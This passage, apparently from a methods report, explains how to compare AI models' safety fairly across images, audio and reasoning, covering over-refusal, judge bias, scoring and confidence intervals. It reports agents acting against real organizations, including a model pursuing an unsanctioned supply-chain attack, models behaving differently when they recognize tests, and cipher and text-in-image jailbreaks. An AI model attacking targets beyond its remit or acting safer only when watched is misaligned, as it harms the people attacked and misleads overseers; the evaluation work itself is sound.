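The blank picture made the model stricter in 10 of the 22 settings and looser in 7, with no clear change in 5. Qwen3-VL-2B's over-refusal rate rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Of two LLaVA versions, Clean became looser, while Mixed, which had safety examples in its training data, became stricter. Thinking can also change the direction. With a blank picture, InternVL3.5-8B refused less when thinking was off and slightly more when it was on. An average over models would hide these differences, and Zhang and colleagues can't yet explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser.

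They also tested whether internal shifts like those Liu and colleagues described affect refusals in a newer model. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 44 of 100 harmless requests without a picture. When the researchers added the picture's average internal shift to the text-only requests, it refused 65. With a random shift of the same size, it refused 39. The picture's shift affects refusals in this model too, but here it makes the model stricter.

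*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a factorial design with eight image conditions and three types of query, and concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, but the two sets of results are compatible. The text does matter more in Li and colleagues' data, where changing it from harmless to harmful raised the refusal rate by 78 to 97 points, and adding a blank picture to a harmful request changed the rate by at most 10.

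However, eight of the ten models refused over 90% of the harmful text requests, and none refused more than about 6% of the harmless ones. With requests this clear-cut, a model's threshold for refusing could change without much effect on these rates. A change would show much more clearly on Zhang and colleagues' risky-sounding requests, so their results are more useful to a company whose users ask about medicines or computer security.

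### Which control rules out what

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Blank picture in place of the real one | The content of the picture causes the change |
| Filler text as long as the picture's tokens | Any longer prompt would cause the change |
| Caption in place of the picture | The added information causes the change, whatever form it takes |
| The same words as typed text and as a picture | The two conditions ask for different things |
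| Image training on harmless data only | Harmful training examples weakened the refusals |
| Text-only training of equal length | Any further fine-tuning would have weakened the refusals |

Zhang and colleagues used the filler control in 15 settings where the blank picture had a clear effect. In 11 of them, the filler did not reproduce the effect. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the picture did, or further, so length alone could explain the result.

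Putting the same words in a picture tests a different risk, because the harmful request itself arrives as an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) did this with 100 requests and three reasoning models, and included a safety reminder in every prompt. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. The reminder evidently worked less well against words in a picture, but the gap could be a different size without a reminder.

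### When the model can't read the picture

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't do much to help with it. For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts that are dangerous only when the text and picture are combined, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach. They labeled a response "safe by accident" if it was harmless but showed no sign that the model had recognized the danger.

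Two of the tested models, Qwen-2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6, had the same unsafe rate of 7.3%. But Qwen-2-VL was safe by accident in 53% of its responses, and MiniCPM-2.6 in only 9%. Leaving out those responses gives unsafe rates of 7.3 / 47 = 15.5% for Qwen-2-VL and 7.3 / 91 = 8.0% for MiniCPM-2.6. Much of Qwen-2-VL's apparent safety may come from poor understanding.

The same problem affects comparisons between pictures and text. Röttger and colleagues rewrote picture prompts as text. For example, "Should I cut this?" with a picture of an arm became "Should I cut my arm?" MiniCPM's unsafe rate fell from 7.3% with pictures to 2.5% with text. GPT-4o's unsafe rate stayed at 1.0%, but its share of accidentally safe responses fell from 5.5% to 0.5%. GPT-4o had misunderstood some of the pictures, and the unsafe rate alone would not have shown this.

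Judging comprehension from the response itself is risky, since a vague answer could be a polite way to avoid a harmful request. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, used a separate, harmless question that asks the model to describe the input. They then counted only the inputs it had understood:

conditional unsafe rate = harmful responses to understood inputs / all understood inputs

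The evaluator should ask this question without any instruction to be cautious. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that models told to be cautious often declined to answer questions about pictures that they had answered under ordinary instructions. The models' outputs still depended on what the picture showed, so declining to describe a picture doesn't prove that a model can't see it.

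Correcting for reading failures can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 harmful requests as typed text and again as pictures of the same words. The model gives harmful help with 100 of the typed requests and 60 of the pictures, but it could read only 400 of the pictures, and all 60 harmful answers came from those:

| Invented figures | Typed text | Picture | Effect of the picture |
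|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | −4 points |
| The 400 requests it could read as pictures | 36 / 400 = 9% | 60 / 400 = 15% | +6 points |

The model seems safer with pictures only because it can't read most of them. The second row uses the same 400 requests for both pictures and typed text. Comparing the 15% with the 10% for all typed requests would be a mistake, because the readable requests might be shorter or blunter than the rest.

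Both effects are valid, but for different questions. A company running this exact model with these pictures will see the four-point decrease. The six-point increase is a better warning of what could happen when an upgrade improves the model's ability to interpret images.

### When the text gives away the harm

A test can also include a picture that makes no difference to whether the request is harmful. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked four popular test sets by having an automated judge assess each request with its picture and then from the text alone. On VLSafe, the judge marked 91.35% of requests as harmful with the picture and 91.08% from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point in all four sets. A model could therefore refuse nearly all of the harmful requests without using the picture.

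This can mislead a developer into thinking that text-only safety training is enough. On one of these sets, a LLaVA 7B model trained for safety on text examples gave safe responses 96.4% of the time, and one trained on pictures and text did so 96.6% of the time. But on Hu and colleagues' own test, where the text is harmless and the danger is in the picture, text-only training did worse than training with pictures.

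Liu and colleagues' results for LLaVA also come from VLSafe. They are still good evidence that adding a picture can weaken a refusal of harmful text, since that comparison requires the harm to be in the text. They don't show how the models handle a danger that only the picture reveals.

To test that, Li and colleagues paired every picture with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the picture was a harmful scene and 89.2% when it contained a written harmful request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% and 61.7% of the time, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that models recognize harm in pictures mainly by reading the words in them. That is plausible, but a scene can also leave the activity unclear, and some answers counted as failures to refuse may have been harmless.

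### Audio

Speech allows a closer match than pictures, because a transcript contains the same words as the recording. An evaluator can give the transcript to both the text-only parent and the adapted model, although the transcript leaves out tone, accent and background sounds. Silence or noise can take the place of a blank picture. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) added such recordings to written requests and found that the presence of audio alone increased problematic responses.

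Mishearing a request can make a speech model look safe, just as misreading an image can make a vision model look safe. In the same study, GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of eight models, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

The direction of the effect also varies for speech input. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey of earlier work, reports that models often accept spoken requests that they would refuse in writing. But in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), moving from text to speech caused no substantial loss of safety, and Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% to 92.1%. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences in both directions. Phi-4 gave more toxic responses to speech, and Qwen2 gave more to text.

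## Measuring safety the same way on both sides

Two models that differ only in one capability can still show a false difference in safety. If one model is allowed longer answers, or the judge misreads one model's style more often than the other's, the result reflects the measurement as well as the capability. Even when both models are measured the same way, which one looks safer can depend on the score used.

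### Choosing a score

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the study of 18 models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones, while the company's chat model GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% and 7%. Of the 17 models in the main ranking, o4-mini came third on harmful prompts alone and GPT-4.1 Mini came seventh. When the researchers subtracted each model's refusals of harmless prompts from its refusals of harmful ones, o4-mini fell to 16th and GPT-4.1 Mini rose to first.

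This difference, the study's calibration score, is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47 for o4-mini and 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

J gives the two kinds of error equal weight. The researchers also tried a version that puts a weight w on harmful prompts and 1 − w on harmless ones. With w = 0.9, the scores are:

o4-mini: 0.9 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.815

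GPT-4.1 Mini: 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.803

The two models now nearly tie, with o4-mini slightly ahead (0.812 and 0.806, using the study's unrounded rates). For every hundred prompts of each kind, GPT-4.1 Mini answers 6 more harmful ones and o4-mini refuses 42 more harmless ones. o4-mini therefore comes out ahead only if a harmful answer is more than seven times as bad as a needless refusal.

Equal weights are useful because nobody has to judge how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and because a model that refuses everything scores zero. But helping someone make a poison is clearly worse than declining a question about chemistry, so many evaluators would want to give harmful answers more weight. Too much weight, though, gives a high score to a model that refuses everything. With w = 0.9, it would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, higher than 12 of the 17 models in the study.

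The weights also apply to rates, but an operator deals with numbers of requests. Suppose that of 10,000 requests that look dangerous, only 100 are. GPT-4.1 Mini would answer 6 more of the harmful requests than o4-mini, and o4-mini would refuse 4,158 more of the harmless ones. The operator should then prefer o4-mini only if one harmful answer is worse than 693 needless refusals. That might be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but hardly of an insulting poem.

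Another way to compare the models is to measure how well each one separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, regardless of its threshold for refusing. The separation score d′, which Zhang and colleagues used for blank pictures, is 1.78 for o4-mini and 2.76 for GPT-4.1 Mini. If OpenAI made GPT-4.1 Mini strict enough to refuse 96% of harmful prompts, as o4-mini does, the same normal-curve model predicts that it would refuse about 16% of harmless ones, compared with o4-mini's 49%. This is a better argument for GPT-4.1 Mini than J alone, although it assumes that OpenAI could change the threshold without affecting the separation.

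When one model does better on both refusal rates, their weights don't affect the ranking. Qwen3 Instruct refused more harmful prompts than Qwen3 Thinking (95% against 89%) and fewer harmless ones (31% against 46%), so it ranks higher under any weighting. The study reports that the Qwen3 and Gemini rankings also reverse between the two measures, but in both families the chat model did better on both rates, so neither ranking reversed. A researcher should report both rates first and use a combined score only when the rates favor different models.

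### Accuracy and false alarms

The choice of score can also reverse the apparent effect of turning on a model's thinking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify text as safe or unsafe. The model gives each text a probability of being unsafe, and the operator sets the minimum probability at which a text counts as unsafe.

At the usual threshold of 50%, thinking raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 8B Llama classifier from 76.9% to 80.6%, but with thinking on, the classifier flagged 15.3% of the safe texts. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts with thinking off and 13.8% with thinking on.

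Thinking had pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the classifier gave near-certain probabilities even when it was wrong. The researchers tracked this by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading off the probability. For a harmless request to write a video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. Raising the threshold enough to remove such an error would also lose many correct detections.

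Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, whether thinking helped depended on how Chegini and colleagues obtained the probabilities. They normally used the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels. With this method, thinking lowered the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B caught from 30.6% to 16.8%. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence as a number, thinking raised the share from 10.0% to 15.5%.

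Thinking also helped on some tests, such as CovidQA, which checks whether answers about Covid-19 agree with their sources. At a 1% false-alarm rate, thinking raised the share of unsupported answers that QwQ-32B caught from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false alarms on this test even at the usual threshold, so the stricter threshold reduced the share it caught by less.

A company that filters millions of ordinary messages should use the result at a low false-alarm rate. A researcher collecting suspicious transcripts for human review may care more about catching as many as possible, and could reasonably leave thinking turned on.

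### Giving both sides the same conditions

Both models should get the same system prompt. The researcher should check the full text that each model receives, because some chat templates add a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none. Other settings are harder to match, because the same value can affect two models differently.

**Token limits.** *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* allowed chat models 500 tokens and reasoning models 4,000, to leave room for the reasoning trace. This probably had little effect on the results, because the judge only decided whether the model refused or complied, which is usually clear from the first few sentences. If the study had measured how useful the harmful instructions were, the chat models would have looked safer than they were, because many of their answers would have been cut off before the dangerous details.

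Latif and colleagues allowed Olmo 3 Think 12,000 tokens and Olmo 3 Instruct 1,024. Their judge looked for substantive help, so the limits may explain part of the gap between Think's 7.6% and Instruct's 3.9%. A fairer test would give both models' answers the same token limit and the reasoning trace a separate, generous one. The UK AI Security Institute reports that raising the cap on computation changes which tasks agents can complete. A low cap could therefore make a slow agent look harmless.

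**Temperature** controls how random the model's choice of words is. Latif and colleagues tested one version of Olmo 3 Instruct at several temperatures. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% up to a temperature of 1.0 and rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's own judge found no harmful help, because the output had degenerated. In the 18-model study, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed J by at most 0.05 for four of five models but lowered DeepSeek R1's by 0.11. A researcher should therefore test each pair at a shared temperature and again at the settings each developer recommends.

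**Provider filters.** Latif and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 the 1,200 AILuminate requests. OpenAI's filter blocked 96, and another 115 came back empty. The researchers counted all 211 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 30 / 1,200 = 2.5%. Leaving them out gives 30 / 989 = 3.0%. Neither figure shows what the model would have done without the filter, which may have blocked the requests the model was most likely to answer badly. Some of the empty replies may not be refusals, because the 1,024-token limit includes hidden reasoning for OpenAI's reasoning models, and the model may have reached it before answering.

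A customer comparing two products should include the effects of their filters, because the filters are part of the product. A researcher studying reasoning should use models without filters if possible, or at least report blocked and empty replies separately for each model.

### Judging the trace, the answer or both

Latif and colleagues define three ways to score a response that includes a reasoning trace:

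- **Ans:** the judge reads only the final answer.
- **Any:** the judge reads the trace and the answer separately, and the response is unsafe if either one is.
- **Full:** the judge reads the whole response and gives one verdict.

Suppose a user asks for a letter that would trick a pensioner into revealing bank details. The model drafts the complete letter in a 5,500-character trace and then decides not to send it. In its 2,500-character answer, it refuses and explains how to recognize such letters.

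| Rule | What the judge reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ans | The refusal | Safe |
| Any | The trace, then the refusal | Unsafe |
| Full | The trace and refusal together | Unsafe if the judge sees the draft |

Under Full, the judge might not see the draft. Latif and colleagues shortened any text over 6,000 characters to its first 4,000 and last 2,000. This response has 8,000 characters, so the shortening would remove a draft between characters 4,000 and 5,000, and the judge would call the response "safe". Under Any, the trace is short enough for the judge to read in full.

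Judging the whole response can also miss harm in the answer itself. In a test of the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, the judge marked 262 answers unsafe when it read them alone, but in 41 of these cases it marked the whole response safe.

Ans is usually the fairest main measure when only one side has a trace, as in the Qwen3 thinking experiment. When users can read the trace, as they can with most open models, Any is a better measure of what they are exposed to.

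### Judges that misread one side

Automated judges make mistakes, and equal error rates on both sides would usually just shrink a real difference. Unequal error rates can create a difference where there is none. The researchers behind *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* counted refusals in two ways, with a list of typical refusal phrases and with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The methods disagreed badly about some models:

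| Model | Harmful refused, by phrases | Harmful refused, by judge | Harmless refused, by phrases | Harmless refused, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 96% | 60% | 78% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 73% | 29% | 1% |

GPT-5 Mini's refusal rate on the harmful prompts was 61 percentage points higher than Gemma's when refusals were identified by a list of phrases, but 13 points lower when the judge identified them. The phrase figures come from one run and the judge's from three, but these gaps are too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 Mini may often use cautious phrases in answers that still help, while Gemma may refuse in words that aren't on the list.

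The judge is probably closer to the truth, but the study's validation can't show that the judge was equally accurate for every model, because the researchers pooled responses from all the models when they compared its verdicts with labels from Claude Opus 4.6. One author checked 50 of those labels. The researchers also dropped the responses on which two judges disagreed and found that J changed by at most 0.042. This is reassuring for the OpenAI pair, whose gap is 0.36, but it can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

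Language-model judges can also disagree about which side is safer. Latif and colleagues gave responses from Olmo 3's base model, and from two models that reinforcement learning produced from it, to three judges:

| Model | Unsafe, by Claude Haiku | Unsafe, by GPT | Unsafe, by Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| General version | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Mathematics version | 46% | 41% | 20% |

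The general training made the model 17 points less safe by Haiku's scores but 7 points safer by Opus's. The two judges also differ on which model is least safe. Latif and colleagues report that the judges ranked their checkpoints similarly overall, but these three checkpoints, which they chose as illustrations, show that the judges can disagree about a particular pair. Their main result, that the general version was much less safe than its base model, was also based on Haiku's scores, so it is less certain than the size of the gap suggests.

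Haiku was often the only judge to mark a response unsafe, and many of those responses discussed a harmful topic at length or gave borderline explanations. Suppose such a judge scores two models that both give truly unsafe answers 10% of the time. It catches 95% of the unsafe answers from each model. It wrongly flags 1% of the chat model's safe answers and 6% of the reasoning model's, which are longer:

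Chat model: 0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 90 = 10.4%

Reasoning model: 0.95 × 10 + 0.06 × 90 = 14.9%

The judge has produced a 4.5-point difference between equally safe models. Adding prompts or rerunning the judge won't remove it. Opus gave the same verdicts 99% of the time when rerun, but a judge can make the same mistakes on every run.

Human labels can detect the problem if the researcher collects enough of them for each side:

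1. Draw a random sample of responses from each side, with extra ones that the judge marked unsafe, since these are rare.
2. Remove the traces, model names and any formatting that reveals which side a response came from.
3. Have at least two people label each response without seeing the judge's verdict.
4. For each side, estimate the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches (s) and the share of safe ones that it flags (f), allowing for the extra responses in step 1.

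The researcher can then correct each side's rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives (14.9 − 6) / (95 − 6) = 10% for the reasoning model and (10.4 − 1) / (95 − 1) = 10% for the chat model, so the false difference disappears. In practice, s and f are uncertain, and people can sometimes guess the side from the writing style.

### Scoring only some of the prompts

Leaving out refusals and measuring only how harmful the remaining responses are can bias the comparison. The capability may affect which prompts a model refuses, so the remaining prompts can differ between the two models. This is selection after treatment, and it can make a safer model look more dangerous.

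Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested a method called MOSAIC, which gives an agent an explicit safety check and a tool for refusing. They added both to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without retraining the models. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent gets further with a harmful task:

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with MOSAIC | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with MOSAIC |
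|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% | 92% | 0% | 91% |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Harm score, tasks not refused | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The bottom row covers every task without MOSAIC but fewer than 10% of them with it, so the much higher harm it shows for both models with MOSAIC doesn't mean that MOSAIC made them more harmful. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the remaining tasks are mostly ones the models don't recognize as harmful and therefore complete.

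GPT-4o's average harm score could have doubled, from 0.31 across all tasks to 0.67 across those it still attempts, without any task becoming more harmful. Out of 100 tasks, the 8 it still attempts contribute about 8 × 0.67 = 5.4 to the total harm. If they contributed the same amount before MOSAIC, the other 92 contributed the rest of the original total of 31, an average of 0.28 each. MOSAIC would then have removed the less harmful attempts and left the most harmful ones unchanged.

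The refusal rates also need some caution, because only one side had a refusal tool. GPT-5 alone had a harm score of just 0.11 and no recorded refusals. It may have declined some tasks in words that the count missed, or failed at them.

Restricting the sample can still be useful. Agarwal and colleagues also trained Microsoft's Phi-4 with MOSAIC and measured how often it leaked private information. The leak rate fell from 38% to 32% over all responses but only from 42% to 41% among helpful ones. Average helpfulness also fell, so the model leaked less mostly because it had become less helpful. The researcher should give the rate over all responses first and use the restricted rate to help explain it.

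Missing answers cause the same kind of trouble. When Latif and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B at temperature 0, it never finished its trace on 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Most of the unfinished traces repeated themselves over and over. The model gave 140 unsafe answers, so its unsafe rate depends on what the researcher does with the missing ones:

| Treatment of missing answers | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
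|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 140 / 1,200 | 11.7% |
| Leave them out | 140 / 765 | 18.3% |
| Count them as unsafe | 575 / 1,200 | 47.9% |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Latif and colleagues treat as VibeThinker's parent, had an unsafe rate of 15.5%. VibeThinker therefore looks safer than its parent if missing answers count as safe and less safe if the researcher drops them. Getting the missing answers is better than choosing either rule. At a temperature of 0.6, VibeThinker answered 97% of the time on a smaller set of 200 requests. Its unsafe rate there was 16.6%, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B.

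If the answers can't be recovered, the researcher should report the first and last rows as the limits of what the result could be. Scoring only the prompts that both models answered compares them on the same prompts, but the result applies only to those prompts, which may be easier or less harmful than the rest.

### Inability that looks like safety

A model may also finish its answer but be harmless only because it couldn't do the task, as when a vision model misreads a picture. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in several styles, including persuasive wording and ciphers such as Morse code. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, helped with 82.8% of the persuasive versions but only 1.4% of the cipher versions. It probably helped less with the ciphers because it couldn't read or write them, not because it was being more careful.

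The scoring made this harder to tell because the researchers decoded every response to a cipher request before judging it. Decoding would have turned a harmful answer in plain English into nonsense, which would have counted as safe.

Inability is a particular problem when the feature makes a model more capable. If reasoning lets a model decode a cipher, its unsafe rate may rise even though its willingness to help hasn't changed. This is a real effect of reasoning, and a company deploying the model should know about it, but refusal training that worked only on plain requests would be the wrong remedy. To find out how much of the effect comes from ability, the researcher can give both sides harmless tasks in the same ciphers and count how many each completes.

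### When one side recognizes the test

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose two models each take a forbidden action in 5% of the cases they recognize as tests and 20% of all other cases. If one recognizes 10% of the tests and the other 50%, their measured rates will be 18.5% and 12.5%. The second model looks six percentage points safer, although both would behave the same way in ordinary use.

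AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations. The agents had open internet access, and the testers had disabled some safety filters. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that targets software other people rely on). An agent in such a test might attack because it believes its targets are part of the exercise. Recognizing the test would then make it look more dangerous than it is. Recognizing a test could also make a model look safer than it is. When AISI tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research, it couldn't rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed their behavior.

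A reasoning model can write in its trace that it suspects a test, while a model that answers directly may have the same suspicion and never mention it. Counting how often each model says it is being tested is therefore an unfair comparison. It would be fairer to ask both models, in a separate session, to sort transcripts into tests and real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) used a check of this kind and found that none of the tested models could reliably tell the simulated transcripts from real deployment data.

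Changing what the model believes is more direct. A researcher could repeat a scenario and tell the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If the model still attacked just as often, it would be less likely to have attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. To compare two models, the researcher could run both on an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of every scenario. If the models differ only in the artificial version, the difference probably comes from recognizing the test.

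## Computing the difference and its uncertainty

After testing both models in the same way, a researcher has to decide how far to trust the difference between their unsafe rates. In the invented pair, model A gave unsafe answers to 4% of 200 harmful requests and model B to 8%. If they had answered different requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.6 to 8.6 percentage points, so B could be anything from slightly safer than A to much less safe. If both models answered the same requests, the researcher can often narrow that range without collecting more answers.

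### The same prompts on both sides

Prompts differ in difficulty, and a model that happened to get the easier ones would look safer than it is. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of luck and lets the researcher compare verdicts prompt by prompt. As in the Qwen3 thinking experiment, McNemar's test counts only the prompts on which the verdicts differ. Write b for the number of prompts on which only B gave an unsafe answer, and c for the number on which only A did:

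z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the models were equally safe, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. With n prompts in total, the difference and its 95% interval are:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A's 8 unsafe answers might all be to prompts that B also answered unsafely, or none of them might be:

| Overlap between A's and B's failures | b | c | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
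|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 0 | 4.0 points (1.3 to 6.7) | 0.004 |
| None | 16 | 8 | 4.0 points (−0.8 to 8.8) | 0.11 |

The unsafe rates are 4% and 8% in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that B is less safe. Readers can't calculate a paired interval from the two rates alone, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) points out. The paper shows how to recover the counts when a study reports an accurate p-value, but evaluators could simply publish b and c.

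Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios where there was no real difference. The traditional exact version was too cautious, with a false-positive rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The formula above exceeded 5% fairly often, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version, a compromise between the two, never exceeded 5%, and it gives the p-values in the table. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either the formula above or the mid-p version.

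The choice of version affects one result from the Qwen3 thinking experiment, in which the 8B model's verdicts changed on roughly 112 requests in one direction and 84 in the other. The formula above and the mid-p version both give a p-value of about 0.046. The exact version gives about 0.053, close to the 0.0535 that Latif and colleagues reported. These values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the evidence is the same, so it would be a mistake to accept the result under one version and dismiss it under another.

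### Working through the Qwen3 pair

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the 18-model study, gives verdicts prompt by prompt for Qwen3 Thinking and Qwen3 Instruct, very probably the two separately trained July checkpoints. A model is right when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Converted to counts over three runs, the results are:

| | 300 harmful prompts | 300 harmless prompts |
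|---|---|---|
| Both right | 256 | 135 |
| Only Instruct right | 30 | 73 |
| Only Thinking right | 10 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 65 |

(For harmful prompts, the study prints 8.0% as the share that both got wrong, but its other figures leave room for only 4 of the 300. McNemar's test doesn't use this count.)

For the harmful prompts, z = (30 − 10) / √40 = 3.16, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. For the harmless ones, z = (73 − 27) / √100 = 4.6, and the p-value is below 0.00001. The intervals for Instruct's advantage are:

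| | Difference | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 6.7 points | 2.6 to 10.7 | 2.4 to 11.0 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 15.3 points | 9.0 to 21.6 | 7.6 to 23.0 |

Pairing helped a lot with the harmless prompts, where an unpaired test would have needed about 450 prompts to be as precise. It helped little with the harmful prompts because the two models rarely failed on the same one. Adding the two differences gives the calibration gap of 0.22 that the study reported. The paired interval runs from 0.145 to 0.295, which is almost the same as the study's interval.

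These intervals are slightly too narrow because the three runs drew their prompts from the same pool, and about 15% of the prompts overlapped between runs. A repeated prompt got the same stored answer, so it added no new information. If each pair of runs shared 15 of its 100 harmful prompts, the standard error should be about 14% larger, and the interval for harmful prompts becomes roughly 2.0 to 11.3 points. The true overlap may be greater, since the study elsewhere reports only 461 distinct prompts with reasoning traces, out of 600 in the three runs. The corrected interval would very likely still exclude zero, but an analyst with the raw data should count each distinct prompt once.

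### How many prompts are enough

A researcher can estimate before the test how many prompts it needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is d. The number of prompts is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. For an unpaired test with unsafe rates p₁ and p₂, v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). To tell 3.9% from 7.6%, the rates of Olmo 3 Instruct and Think, the calculation is:

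v = 0.039 × 0.961 + 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.1077

n = 7.85 × 0.1077 / 0.037² ≈ 617 prompts a side

In a paired test, v is the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ, minus d². *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the lower and upper limits of that share for two medical tests used on the same patients. For Instruct and Think, the limits are 3.7% if Think also fails every prompt that Instruct fails, and 10.9% if their failures are unrelated. The paired test therefore needs between about 204 and 617 prompts. A small pilot would show where in that range the required number falls.

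Researchers sometimes misuse this calculation after the test. The 18-model study dismissed the Gemini difference of −0.13 because its magnitude was just below the study's detection limit of 0.14. But that limit applies to a single run with 100 prompts of each kind, and pooling three runs lowers it to about 0.08. The pooled interval for Gemini excludes zero.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

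A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this randomness from the luck of which prompts the test contains. If a model answers each of n prompts K times, the variance of its average score is:

[variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt) / K] / n

In Miller's example, prompts range evenly from those a model always gets right to those it always gets wrong. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between prompts remain.

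*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that repeated answers help most when combined with pairing. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant with neither technique, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the gain may differ for refusals.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the researcher wants to study the model at temperature zero. A model that refuses one prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might then always refuse the first and never refuse the second. This makes refusal rates differ more between prompts, and the average may shift as well.

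The standard error has to account for groups of related answers, such as several answers to one prompt or to several versions of one request. Some jailbreak sets combine a few hundred requests with dozens of disguises, so the same request appears many times. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error on a reading test about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for them by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

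### More prompts do not replace more training runs

With enough prompts, a researcher can measure the difference between two checkpoints almost exactly. But retraining each model with a different seed might change that difference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safety varies from seed to seed.

They began with base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own filtering and mixing. Every recipe had three pretraining runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds, which made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. They then calculated how closely these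 failure rates agreed between models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers:

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 |
| One data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data overlapped much less in their failures, and two from separate runs on different data overlapped only slightly less than that. This ranking held in all 25 recipes.

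Reusing the same seed doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and models from different runs correlated at only 0.844. Small differences in how graphics processors order their calculations were enough to make the runs diverge.

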